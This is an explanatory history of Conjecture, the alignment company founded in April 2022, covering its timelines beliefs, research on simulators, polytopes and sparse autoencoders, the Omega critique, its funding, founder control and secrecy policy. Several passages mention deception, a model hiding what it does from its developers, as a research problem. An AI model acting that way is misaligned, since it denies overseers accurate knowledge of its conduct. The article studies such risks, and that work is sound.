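# Conjecture's founding plan: the April 2022 announcement, its parts and what became of them

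## The April 2022 announcement and the beliefs behind it

Conjecture is a London company that Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour announced on 8 April 2022. They founded it to research AI alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend, and planned to fund the research by selling software products. They expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work, to arrive within years, and they thought almost nobody was preparing for it. Leahy was chief executive until 2026. In March of that year he wrote that the project was coming to an end.

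### EleutherAI and the decision to start a company

Conjecture grew out of EleutherAI, a group of volunteers who gathered on the chat service Discord in July 2020. OpenAI had just presented GPT-3, a large language model (a program that learns to continue text), but had not released it for download. Leahy, Black and Leo Gao started EleutherAI to build an open equivalent. The volunteers published the Pile, a training dataset of more than 800 gigabytes of text, in December 2020. They released GPT-Neo in March 2021 and GPT-J in June 2021. GPT-J had six billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and was the largest open model of its kind at the time. GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion parameters, followed in February 2022.

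In 2019, while a student, Leahy built a setup in his dormitory room to train a model like OpenAI's GPT-2. He later worked as a researcher at the German AI company Aleph Alpha, according to the biography in ivy.fm's *Podcast appearances and mentions of connor leahy*. Black was the technical lead of EleutherAI's effort to build larger models. Alfour had a background in programming languages and cryptocurrency, and met Leahy through EleutherAI.

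People worried about AI risk criticised EleutherAI for speeding up AI development. Leahy replied in a mid-2022 interview that nearly all the harm from GPT-3 had happened when OpenAI published its paper, because the only real secret was that such a model was possible. He said that interpretability researchers had since used GPT-J, and that five core members had changed jobs because of EleutherAI, four of them moving into alignment. He also conceded that releasing GPT-J might have been a mistake.

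Leahy left the volunteer model for practical reasons. Volunteers did the interesting work but neglected tasks such as fixing bugs and collecting data, and the problem grew once pandemic restrictions eased and people had other ways to spend their evenings. In the autumn of 2021 Nat Friedman, then chief executive of the software-hosting company GitHub, offered EleutherAI help, gave it money, and, at a meeting in Germany, asked Leahy whether he had considered starting a company, which he had. Leahy travelled to the San Francisco Bay Area to meet people in Friedman's circle and the charitable funders of AI safety work.

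### What the founders announced

Conjecture (2022), an announcement of roughly a thousand words, gave the company's aim as scaling alignment research and named its backers. Besides Friedman, the backers included the investor Daniel Gross; Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe; Arthur Breitman, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Tezos; Andrej Karpathy, who then led AI work at Tesla; and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed that November. Most of the early staff came from EleutherAI. The founders made Conjecture a for-profit company because they thought this was the quickest way to raise money while keeping control.

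Conjecture described its field as prosaic alignment, which is alignment research that assumes developers will build AGI with today's kind of machine learning. In its experimental work, it planned to train and study state-of-the-art models "without pushing the capabilities frontier", a promise to stay behind the leaders in making AI systems more capable, as distinct from safer. Its conceptual work would address problems such as deception, where a model hides what it is doing from its developers, and inner alignment, the question of whether a system's learned goal is the one its developers trained it towards.

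The founders listed three initial directions and gave a reason for each. One was a new way of thinking about language models. Much alignment theory had been about agents that choose actions to reach a goal. The founders proposed to treat a GPT-like model as a simulator, which can produce many different text-writing characters or processes ("simulacra") without being an agent with a goal. They hoped this view would raise different questions about alignment and help them predict how language models would change as they got larger.

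Another direction was mechanistic interpretability, which means studying a neural network's internal parts to work out how it computes its answers. Chris Olah, a pioneer of the field, had traced "circuits", small groups of connected units that do one job. Conjecture wanted methods that would still work on models with many billions of parameters. Its examples were finding and editing the place where a model stores a fact, training a language model to label a network's neurons, and identifying the general procedures a model uses to learn a task from examples in its prompt. The last direction, history and philosophy of alignment, meant mapping the existing approaches, translating between them and returning to ideas that researchers had dropped too soon.

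Adam Shimi, an independent researcher who had joined the staff, would host outside conceptual researchers and run an incubator for new ones. The company would publish mainly on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, but only after an internal review. Its rule was "non-disclosure-by-default" because it was concerned about infohazards, true information that could do harm if it spread. Here that mostly meant ideas that would speed up AI.

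Conjecture considered itself closest in spirit to Redwood Research, a Californian nonprofit that does hands-on alignment experiments. It saw itself as sharing an interest in interpretability and a belief in scale with Anthropic, an AI company founded by former OpenAI staff in 2021, but said it would put more weight on conceptual work. The next day, adamShimi (2022) opened a two-day question session, *AMA Conjecture, A New Alignment Startup*, in which Leahy drew sharper distinctions. He said that Conjecture's agenda had "higher variance" than Redwood's, that it would train its own large models where he believed Redwood used public ones, and that it was a business in London. In the mid-2022 interview he called Redwood and Anthropic similar bets and Conjecture the uncorrelated one. A reader fairly objected that organisations in the same area of California could still be doing quite different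 research. Leahy's argument relied on both location and research method, which are separate things.

In the April session, a questioner named Ofer pointed out that Conjecture's website introduced it as an "artificial general intelligence company" and asked how it would avoid worsening race dynamics, the pressure on AI developers to move faster because their rivals do. Leahy called the wording overzealous and promised to change it. He said that, beyond a public statement and consistent conduct, he had no reliable way to prove to other developers that Conjecture was not competing with them.

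### The worldview, link by link

The founders wrote that they "default to short timelines", generally subscribe to the scaling hypothesis, and think it likely that the first AGI will use modern machine-learning architectures and learning methods. Short timelines are the belief that AGI will arrive within years rather than many decades. The scaling hypothesis is the claim that much greater AI ability mainly requires larger models, more data and more computing power. The founders described aligning superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, as the ultimate problem.

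These beliefs support one another. If scale is the main ingredient, then money and chips largely determine the rate of progress, and an early date becomes plausible. An early date leaves little time for anyone to invent a different kind of AI, so the first AGI will probably resemble the models of 2022. Research on those models should then carry over, at least in part. Some behaviour appears only in large models, so the research needs large models, which require capital. The founders did not spell out this reasoning. The announcement covered timelines in four words, without a date, probability or argument, and gave no more support for the two beliefs beside them. A reader asked under the announcement what the scaling hypothesis meant and whether the company thought very large language models would have superhuman abilities. The reply linked to an essay by the writer Gwern Branwen to answer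 the first question and did not address the second.

Leahy gave his reasons in the mid-2022 interview. He said that no organisation in the field was fully committed to planning for AGI in five years, and that Conjecture would be. He thought a 30% chance of AGI that soon was enough to justify this, because a five-year deadline calls for work that a fifteen-year one does not, and hardly anyone was doing that work. This argument about where to put effort can be right even if AGI probably takes longer, but only if the neglected work exists and a new company can do it in time.

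Leahy explained the 30% figure most fully in a January interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Connor Leahy on AI Progress, Chimps, Memes, and Markets* (2023). He had repeatedly named something AI would not do for a long time and then watched it happen. Around 2019 he stopped waiting for the next surprise before revising his forecasts. He invoked a standard principle of probability theory, that a person who expects future evidence to push a belief in a known direction should move the belief now. He thought the hardware was sufficient and most of the software existed, and that "two to five insights" were missing, each about as hard as inventing the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3. With luck and good direction, he thought, researchers could find all of them in a year. He gave AGI a 30% chance of arriving within four or five years, 50% by 2030 or 2035, and 99% by 2100, with a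 1% chance that it already existed and nobody had noticed. He half-jokingly called these figures his "joke timeline".

The principle is sound, and someone whom progress has surprised ten times should expect faster progress. But whether that means AGI in 2028 or 2045 depends on a model of what remains to be done. Leahy said that he had such a model, that it was probably wrong, and that he would not describe it, because a list of the missing pieces could help someone build AGI. Outsiders could therefore check how often progress had surprised him, but not his estimate of what remained. In 2022 he offered a rougher test, which was to imagine an audience watching the arrival of GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E in a horror film, and ask when they would start screaming. A commenter replied that the same audience would have screamed around 1970 at SHRDLU, a program that conversed about toy blocks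 and led to no general intelligence in the following decades. I think this objection rules out using the test to estimate dates, because the test measures how alarming a demonstration looks.

The missing insights also qualify the company's belief in scale, because on a strict reading of the scaling hypothesis, bigger models would be enough. Leahy told the Future of Life Institute that the published scaling laws, curves that show a model's prediction error falling smoothly as it grows, predict only that error and not which tasks the model will learn. His view was closer to "scale plus a few ideas", which fits the word "generally" in the announcement.

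He gave less support for the belief that AGI would come from modern neural networks. He told Ethan Perez, a safety researcher who asked several of the hardest questions in adamShimi's session, that practical experience of alignment could be useful even if AGI had some other architecture, "which we don't believe will be the case". Such experience might limit the damage if the belief is wrong, but that isn't an argument for the belief. Charlie Steiner asked whether interpretability tools made in 2022 would work on more general systems, and how. Leahy said they would, but that explaining why might be an infohazard, so he wanted to put the explanation through internal review first. Another reader later asked how the review had gone, but got no reply.

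Leahy gave the most detail about large models. Perez asked why the founders did not join a laboratory that already had them. Leahy answered that a newcomer to an existing organisation cannot simply get a team for an unusual idea. He said that training its own models would help Conjecture build products and let it control the experiments, compare models of different sizes, and watch a model change during training. Conjecture could also study properties that might appear only near the state of the art, where most models were private. His reasoning drew on his experience at EleutherAI, where sceptics had told him to name three experiments that needed a model the size of GPT-3. He thought this demand missed the point, since most of what he knew came from building such models and studying them closely.

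The announcement also relies heavily on an unstated premise, that alignment is hard and will not solve itself. Leahy said in mid-2022 that people would certainly solve it given a hundred years, but not necessarily in five years with few researchers. He therefore wanted scale in research too, with many small teams trying unrelated ideas in the hope that one would stumble on a way of seeing the problem that made it tractable. He guessed that a first solution would be some constraint on a network that gave researchers grounds to believe it would never deceive them.

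### The 2023 staff survey

In April 2023, a year after the launch, Maris Sala surveyed the company's employees about their beliefs and received 23 responses. Conjecture (2023) published the results in May. The first question was about the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity. The second was about the probability of AI causing such an outcome for any reason, including deliberate misuse. Each question received 22 usable answers.

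The median estimate was 70% for loss of control and 80% for all causes, and the means were 59% and 71%. Nobody answered below 10% on either question. The means are well below the medians, so a minority of the staff was considerably less pessimistic than the typical colleague. Respondents complained that neither question had a deadline; Sala suspected that they had roughly this century in mind. They also took into account whatever safety work Conjecture and others might do.

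Eighteen people gave a date for AGI, using the definition on the forecasting site Metaculus. Most put their median at 2030 or 2035, and the medians ranged from 2027 to 2035. Their uncertainty skewed toward later dates. The median year by which they were 75% confident AGI would have arrived was 2039, but one respondent put it at 2300. The Metaculus community's forecast was 2031, and Sala warned that it had probably anchored the staff's answers.

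The poll is good evidence of what the company believed, but it is weak evidence about AI because a company that says AGI is near and dangerous attracts applicants who already agree, and once hired they talk mostly to each other. The two popular dates are also the two that Leahy had named for even odds three months earlier. A preference for round numbers, the Metaculus figure or his influence as chief executive could each explain the match, and 18 answers are too few to tell which did. The survey does show that most of the staff thought AGI would probably take longer than five years, so for them planning for five years was a precaution.

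### The same dates in late 2026

At least one leading researcher now expects AGI sooner than most of the staff did. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reported that Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years. By AGI he means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. His estimate points to 2028 or 2029, before both of the years, 2030 and 2035, that Leahy had named for even odds in January 2023. Hassabis had almost four more years of evidence, and may have had a different kind of system in mind.

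AGI forecasts depend heavily on how AGI is defined, and the founders' announcement gives neither a definition nor a year. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, compared several current forecasts and found that the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report* also leaves AGI undefined, though it predicts AGI in 2027, so nobody can say in advance what would make the prediction wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel set a demanding standard, AI that beats the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work for no more than five times the human cost, and its median date was 2050. Leahy offered definitions in 2023, but they differed widely. The looser one was a system that can learn any task to human level with reasonable effort, and he was willing to argue that GPT-3 already qualified. Under the stricter one, an AGI facing the problem of how proteins fold would have to invent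 AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure program, by itself.

Recent evidence on whether forecasters overestimate or underestimate AI progress favours the founders. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the preceding 18 months and found that superforecasters, people with strong records in predicting world events, had underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd's comparison starts in 2025, so it cannot show that a date chosen in 2022 was right, but it counts against the complaint that people who planned for short timelines had simply believed the hype.

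## The first research programme and how good it was

Conjecture expected advanced AI soon, so it needed to produce useful research quickly. During 2022 its staff published a new way of thinking about language models, a proposed unit for analysing neural networks, and a method for extracting a network's features that became a standard interpretability tool. Critics called the research as a whole poor, and the company partly agreed.

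### Language models as simulators

The simulator idea from the April announcement became a long essay by janus, a pseudonym that two staff members shared. A GPT-like model assigns a probability to every possible next word. To generate a passage, a program picks a word according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Janus compared this loop to a physics simulation, in which a fixed law determines each state of the world from the one before. The law applies to both rocks and people, though only people have goals. In this comparison, the model is the law, and the characters in its text are among the things the law governs.

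Janus argued that a language model is distinct from the agents it simulates, whereas older alignment theory had mostly assumed that the trained system was itself the agent to worry about. Two characters with opposite goals can share a scene, and both disappear when the scene changes, because training gives the network no incentive to preserve either. Janus gave the name "prediction orthogonality thesis" to the general claim that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goal, at any level of competence up to the limit of its own ability. A model may therefore give a poor answer even when it has the knowledge to give a good one. Janus described a user who got a bad answer, then got a good one by asking how a super-smart AI would answer the same question.

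The argument about incentives depends on the model never producing text during training. Developers now also train leading models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for text it generates, so the argument applies less well to them. One reader at the time called the essay the most important conceptual breakthrough of 2022. Another complained that talk of simulacra did not help explain why GPT-4 gave a particular answer. A former EleutherAI associate of the founders wrote that the core idea dated from 2021 at the latest and that another year's work had not made it technically adequate. Many newcomers found the vocabulary Janus offered useful, but Janus did not test it with experiments.

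### The polytope lens

In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) asked what basic unit researchers should use to describe a network. Single neurons are the obvious candidates, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responded to both dog noses and metal poles. Researchers had therefore turned to directions, weighted combinations of neurons that often match a single concept better.

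When Black and colleagues multiplied all of a layer's activity for a picture of a cougar by the same number, the network classified the picture as a cheetah. This should not happen if the direction of the activity carries the meaning and its size only the intensity.

This happens because neurons have thresholds. A common type of neuron, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The inputs at which it switches on form a flat boundary through the space of possible inputs. Two such neurons can divide that space into four regions, and further layers add boundaries that bend where they cross earlier ones. Within each of the resulting regions, called polytopes, every neuron either stays on or stays off, so the whole network reduces to one matrix multiplication plus a constant. A neighbouring region has a slightly different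 matrix and constant. A "spline code", with a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one, identifies each region.

For a simple ReLU network this description is exact, but whether the regions correspond to meanings has to be tested. Black and colleagues made three predictions. A polysemantic direction should pass through several regions that each have a single meaning, boundaries should be densest where the meaning changes, and the regions should show when a direction has left the range in which its usual meaning holds. They reported supporting evidence from image classifiers and language models. They also acknowledged that the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of neurons and that polytopes are much harder to reason about than directions, so polytopes would have to predict more to be worth using.

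### Refine and the eight-month retrospective

Adam Shimi ran Refine, an incubator at Conjecture meant to widen the range of ideas in the field by producing researchers with radically different agendas of their own. In Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment*, he argued that newcomers overestimated how much mathematics and machine learning they needed, and that people who started alone got almost no feedback.

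In *What I Learned Running Refine*, Shimi (2022) scored the first group of participants zero out of five by that measure. Two were pursuing their own projects, though these were close to established approaches, and one was still developing an agenda. Another had found an opportunity to help the field grow, and the last felt a need for more training. Shimi had advertised mainly on effective-altruist and rationalist websites, which drew similar people, and he thought he should have selected harder for independence and taught the existing research earlier. All five said they would highly recommend the programme, and between them they published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum. But Shimi had also come to doubt the goal, because training others to find new directions leaves them to answer the hardest question, and he planned no second round.

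On 23 November, the day before Shimi's post, Conjecture (2022) published a retrospective on its first eight months. The company judged that most of its work had "not made meaningful progress on the alignment problem". It rated the practical usefulness of polytopes as negligible, since they did not yet let anyone do anything new, and thought it had spent too long polishing the paper. It had put months into the simulators essay, which experienced researchers did not find helpful. It had also spent months making its research look clear to funders, and had been too quick to dismiss cooperation with other organisations.

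The main remedy was for staff to work faster, in short cycles, and publish rough results. The company reported that its interpretability team had already learned more in two months this way than in the previous six. *Conjecture: a retrospective after 8 months of work* (Leahy, Black and colleagues, 2022) also appeared on the Alignment Forum, where Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, strongly supported publishing rough results. He said the field had many small findings that someone could get and write up in a day. He agreed that Conjecture had not yet reached the core of the alignment problem. Ben Pace said the team had been far more competent than he expected. Alex Flint was less sure about speed, because people who had made real progress on alignment seemed to have thought about the problem for a long time. He asked how the team chose a topic for a two-week sprint.

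### Sparse autoencoders

Within a month, the faster method produced the company's most influential result, which Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge published in December 2022 as an interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*.

The report addressed the same problem of neurons with several meanings. A layer of 256 units has room for only 256 perpendicular directions, so a network that gave every feature its own could store at most 256 features. But most features are absent from most inputs. A paragraph about tax law, for example, seldom mentions dog breeds. The network can therefore let the directions overlap slightly, because overlapping features rarely occur together and interfere. A ReLU also blocks interference too weak to reach its threshold. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a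 network could store many more features this way. Anthropic researchers had called this arrangement superposition and had produced evidence for it earlier in 2022.

Superposition makes features hard to extract because there are more unknowns than equations. Sharkey and colleagues supplied the missing constraint by assuming that only a few features are active at a time. Their autoencoder is a small network that takes in the activity x of a layer with h units, converts it into a longer list c of J numbers, and rebuilds x from that list. To rebuild it, the autoencoder multiplies each number in c by a learned direction and adds up the results. Those directions form a "dictionary", D, and the hope is that each one is a feature. Training minimises

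L = (1/h) ‖x − Dc‖² + (α/J) Σ|cⱼ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, adds to the loss for every active entry in c, which pushes most entries to zero. α sets the strength of this penalty.

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so the team first built artificial data with known features. They drew 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space and mixed about five of them into each data point at random strengths. They then found the closest learned direction for each true feature and averaged the cosine similarities, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. The autoencoder recovered the features well when α was between about 0.03 and 0.3, and almost completely with dictionaries one to eight times the true size. This surprised the team, because the loss doesn't include the true features and the autoencoder could have rebuilt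 the data accurately in some other way.

The true features of a language model are not known, so the team looked for indirect signs of a good dictionary. On the artificial data, units that never activated were a sign that the dictionary was too large or the penalty too heavy. Separately trained dictionaries also agreed when they had found the correct features, since incorrect dictionaries can differ in many ways. On a small language model that the team had trained, with 31 million parameters, these signs did not appear as expected. Even a dictionary of 102,400 features had no inactive units, and the similarity between dictionaries never rose above about 0.4. The team cautiously suggested that the model might hold more than 100,000 features, and warned that extracting the features of a large model might take more computation than training it.

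Readers quickly pointed out a weakness in the artificial data, which had only two features per dimension, so the directions hardly interfered with one another. The team accepted that this probably explained much of the difference from the language model. Another commenter wrote that researchers at Anthropic had been working on very similar things.

In a later review of the report, Sharkey listed further mistakes. Dividing the penalty by J weakened it when a larger dictionary required a stronger one, and the autoencoders on the language model had probably had too little training. He also regretted giving the figure of 100,000, which many people had taken too seriously. The penalty also makes the autoencoder systematically underestimate values. If the right value is 2 and the loss is (x − 2)² + x, the loss is lowest at x = 1.5.

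### What became of the method

Two groups developed the approach in 2023. Sharkey supervised one of them. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, by that group, reported that the features were, on average, easier to interpret than neurons or the results of other decomposition methods. The work appeared first at a NeurIPS workshop (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues) and then in the main programme of ICLR (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024). Both are leading machine-learning conferences. The other group, at Anthropic, trained autoencoders on eight billion data points from a one-layer model. Researchers later scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4.

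Sharkey estimated that the report had advanced this line of work by 0.1 to 4 months. The estimate is modest for an author judging his own work, and the comment about Anthropic supports it, since the method would have arrived soon without Conjecture.

Opinion of sparse autoencoders has since become more critical. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) presented evidence that the usual quality scores are broadly similar for trained networks and networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave the method lower priority after disappointing results on practical tasks.

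Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, repeated the artificial-data test on four modern designs under harder conditions, with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, or 32 per dimension. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real data, the best design recovered 43% of all features and the other three only 7–9%, mostly the most common ones. All four still accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, so good reconstruction did not mean that a design had found the features. None of the four used the L1 penalty from the 2022 test, so the comparison is not exact, but the results support the objection that two features per dimension made that test too easy.

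Korznikov and colleagues then compared normal autoencoders on real language models with versions that had some parts fixed at random values or kept close to them. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for the normal ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour. One restricted version could still turn each direction by up to about 37 degrees, so it could still learn something. Even so, the results mean that high scores on these tests are weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the features a model uses.

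*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 138 studies and found that the usefulness of sparse autoencoders depended on the task and on what they were compared with. In a test that tried to make a model answer in a chosen language, a simple method that worked directly on the model's activity scored 84.5 and the autoencoder version scored 42.3, although the two used different layers. Lamsiyah and colleagues also stressed that changing a feature can alter a model's behaviour even if the model does not normally use that feature.

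Sparse autoencoders have also had successes. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) describes using them to search for equivalent mathematical statements in different proof languages. With extra weight on rare features, the autoencoder features beat every alternative in tests across several layers and dictionary sizes. A random dictionary of the same size did worse than the model's raw activity on every task, so the learned features mattered here. Without the extra weight, they did worse than the raw activity in 15 of 18 comparisons. As of 2026, sparse autoencoders are useful for some purposes, but the hope that they would recover a language model's true features remains unproven.

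### The Omega critique

In June 2023 two anonymous authors calling themselves Omega published a long critique of Conjecture on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong. They said one was a technical AI safety researcher with more than four years' experience and the other a non-technical member of the effective altruism community. They also criticised the company's funding, governance and candour, and Leahy's effect on race dynamics.

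Omega's criticism of the research became harsher as they revised it. In an early version, Omega wrote that Conjecture's public work, taken together, would "at best" meet the standard of a workshop paper, which is lower than that of a main conference. They later revised this to say it would not meet that standard. Omega thought the researchers had left their assumptions unclear, chosen favourable evidence and sounded more confident than they should have. Omega considered two projects by Redwood Research more original and more rigorous.

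Conjecture's leaders called the document "a hit piece, whether intentional or not". They objected that it focused on outdated strategy and on private conversations whose details Omega withheld, and they declined to answer it point by point. They agreed that their research output had been weak, and pointed out that they had already said so in the retrospective. Omega softened the tone in places but kept the main criticisms.

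The most useful argument in the comments was between Marius Hobbhahn and Rohin Shah, both AI safety researchers. Hobbhahn objected to judging a high-risk research group by its early output, because such a group expects to find little until it has a big success. He also noted that Conjecture had presented most of its posts as preliminary. Shah replied that funders have to decide somehow, and that anyone can claim to be pursuing a high-risk strategy. A defender should give reasons to expect a success from this particular team.

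Hobbhahn answered that funders should look at how a team works and how it responds to failure, and he thought Conjecture had responded well by speeding up. He said the sparse-autoencoder report and a study of networks' weight matrices had led several independent researchers to change direction, and that three people had done work of this kind in about two weeks. Omega welcomed that evidence but said the failures counted too, and that $10 million and a team of about twenty were a lot to devote to speculation. Hobbhahn thought only about eight people had worked on the public research.

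The later record counts against the charge that Conjecture's research fell below workshop standard. The paper that grew out of the 2022 report passed review at a workshop and then at a main conference. The paper added the convincing experiments on language models, so the acceptances are not Conjecture's own, but the report already contained the method, a controlled test and a frank account of where the method failed, which is ordinary material for a workshop. Omega's complaint about favourable evidence fits the report badly, although outsiders who wanted to repeat the work had to write their own code because Conjecture's was proprietary.

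Omega also overlooked the report when they assessed the research. They examined simulators, polytopes and the company's secrecy policy as representative work, because the leadership had been most enthusiastic about these in the third quarter of 2022, before the report existed. The former EleutherAI associate, who was also disappointed in Conjecture, named the polytope paper as one of its few good posts and did not mention autoencoders either. Informed critics could still miss the company's biggest success six months after it was published. This supports Hobbhahn's warning about early output. Shah's question is harder to answer, because little in the team's record before December 2022 would have given a funder reason to expect that success.

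The doubts raised in 2025 and 2026 make the success less valuable, but they don't make the report worse, because it had already stated that its checks failed on a real model. The company's own verdict of November 2022 also largely stands. Conjecture had set out to solve alignment within a few years, and a method that arrived a few months early and whose value is still disputed did not bring it close. The company did not build on the method for long. It changed its agenda, and Sharkey and other interpretability researchers then left.

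## Paying for safety research with products, founder control and secrecy

The founders expected investors to pay for Conjecture's early research. Later, the company would earn income from software products built on models less advanced than the leading ones. The founders would keep control of the company so that investors could not turn it away from safety. Secrecy would keep other developers from learning of any discovery that made AI more capable.

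### Why a company and not a charity

The founders argued that a for-profit company could interest many investors, choose those who supported its mission, and so offer researchers years of security. Ethan Perez questioned this in adamShimi's April 2022 session. He pointed out that FTX and other donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with money and careers, already had plenty to give. He added that products take a lot of work to build and maintain, and that profitable ones are especially likely to worsen race dynamics.

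Leahy replied that charitable funders were good at small and medium grants, but Conjecture had wanted an eight-figure investment at once, for an unproven team with unusual ideas. These funders also set more hurdles and conditions than Silicon Valley investors, which some of the founders had not expected. FTX's charitable fund did not exist when Conjecture started raising money. He said the choice depended on circumstances, and that a charitable contract worth $200 million a year would change the strategy. He wanted Conjecture, within five years, to be able to use a billion dollars to set up many research teams of three to ten people.

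The founders had not chosen a product at launch. They mentioned paid access to useful models, interpretability tools and complete online applications as possibilities. They planned to spend the first months on infrastructure, then try several prototypes and develop the most popular. Separate teams would build the products so research engineers could keep working on alignment. Leahy expected this part to be easy because economic opportunities were "falling from the sky like candy". He thought existing AI abilities left room for many companies to make large profits without competing with one another.

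### What the company raised and spent

*Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* (Omega, 2023) put Conjecture's 2022 funding at roughly $10 million, mostly from commercial investors. The staff grew from four in late 2021 to at least 22 by mid-2023. One backer was Ian Hogarth of the investment firm Plural. Plural justified the investment partly on commercial grounds, arguing that customers would prefer safer models, all else being equal, and that alignment would therefore probably become a key feature of advanced AI.

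Conjecture also sought money from effective altruists. In August 2022 it shared plans with the FTX fund and about 15 people who could recommend grants. When FTX collapsed that November, Conjecture lost a named investor, Sam Bankman-Fried, and a possible donor. Omega reported that a funding round aimed at effective altruist investors had largely failed, that the company then turned more towards venture capital, and that lack of money was the main reason its growth slowed in 2023. Omega did not date the round, so it is unclear how much FTX's collapse contributed to its failure. The collapse supports Leahy's decision not to rely on charitable donors alone.

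Company filings suggest that more money came in than Omega knew about. Endole's *Conjecture Ltd*, which summarises those filings, gives the company's finances at the end of 2024 and the change over the year. These figures imply that at the end of 2023 Conjecture had about £7.7 million in cash and £8.9 million in total assets, against liabilities of £21.1 million. A year later the liabilities were only £376,000, but cash had fallen by just £4.8 million, so the company cannot have paid off the difference from its own bank account.

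The most likely explanation is that investors had provided funding that could convert into shares, a common arrangement for young companies, and that most of it converted in 2024. If so, they may have invested as much as £21 million by the end of 2023. This is an inference, because Endole does not identify the creditors, and the recorded value of such an investment can differ from the cash received.

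The filings give no sales figure, but the products did not earn enough to cover Conjecture's costs. The company had £2.86 million in cash at the end of 2024, enough for about seven months at the rate its cash fell that year. It reported 21 employees for 2024, four fewer than the year before.

### Verbalize and the pull towards the frontier

Conjecture released its first product, a transcription service called Verbalize, in early 2023. Omega found it easy to use but no more powerful than existing open models such as OpenAI's Whisper, though they knew of no detailed test. They thought it had not yet succeeded commercially, but it was only a few months old. They estimated that about a third of the staff worked on products. Leahy had said that product work would not take people away from alignment, but until the products earned enough to cover the salaries of the people working on them, that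 money had to come from the same budget as alignment research.

Omega thought even a successful product would cause problems. A competitor could copy it and build a better version on a state-of-the-art model, for instance by paying to use OpenAI's. To keep up, Conjecture would have to train a frontier model, which would add to the AI race, or rent one from a rival, which would help fund that rival. A popular product would also draw more investment into AI. Omega expected the company to struggle with products and eventually decide to scale up its language models, although they considered this risk much smaller than the risk from Anthropic.

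Leahy's belief that opportunities were abundant does not answer the point about copying, because the same opportunities were open to everyone else. He had said Conjecture would compete by building a reliable way to develop and test product ideas, but other companies could do that too. Verbalize entered a market that already had several competitors.

The rest of Omega's argument is less certain, because a company can also stay behind the frontier and accept lower sales. Conjecture had little choice, since £7.7 million would not have paid for a frontier model. The temptation that worried Omega would have been strongest after a commercial success, which Verbalize was not.

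Omega also criticised Conjecture for hiring too quickly. Start-ups are usually advised to stay small until they have a product that customers want. Omega thought this applied even more strongly to alignment, where it is harder to tell whether an idea is working, and that a larger staff would make it harder to change direction. One commenter replied that staying only slightly behind the state of the art takes a lot of engineers. Conjecture did change its research agenda in late 2022, when it had about twenty staff, but it lost staff afterwards.

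### Founder control

The founders held a supermajority of the voting shares and full control of the board, and told investors they meant to keep both indefinitely, even if the company went public. In April 2022 the board had one seat, which Leahy held, and he would have a triple vote if the board expanded. Sid Black later became a director but left the board in December 2023. Endole lists Leahy as the only remaining officer.

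These terms limited what investors could force the company to do, but nobody outside it could restrain the founders. A questioner in adamShimi's session asked what would keep Conjecture acting in humanity's interest if it built an aligned AGI first. Leahy said that no reliable mechanism existed and that most attempts were "security theater". As assurance, he pointed to his past conduct and pledged to remain in control.

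Omega thought a mechanism was possible and suggested that voting control pass to an independent board after a trigger, such as the company reaching a certain value or signs that AGI was imminent. Investors would keep their financial stake. Omega estimated that venture capitalists owned about a third of Conjecture, and considered its ordinary company structure worse than those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which at least had special arrangements for oversight. A commenter found it absurd to present OpenAI as an example of responsibility. Omega replied that they were comparing only the legal structures and had concerns about both companies.

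Leahy was right that no board can guarantee good conduct, but an imperfect check can still be better than none. Founder control also does not remove the need for more money, and investors can refuse to fund the next round even if they cannot outvote the founder.

### The infohazard policy

Leahy thought it "almost guaranteed" that serious work on prosaic alignment would produce ideas for making AI more capable. Publication cannot be undone, so he wanted researchers to have time to consider each result before releasing it. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy*, published in July 2022, covered code and theories for training networks faster, and even the company's interest in a published technique for doing so.

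Each project was secret, private or public. Only people on a written list were supposed to know what a secret project was about or who worked on it. Named groups, such as the staff of Conjecture and Redwood, could share private information. Any new technical or conceptual project that might conceivably advance AI capabilities was to start as secret.

Conjecture justified these divisions with a calculation. If each of 30 employees has a 95% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. Even at 99% each, it is only 74%. The calculation treats the employees as independent, but it shows why a secret is safer with four people than with the whole company.

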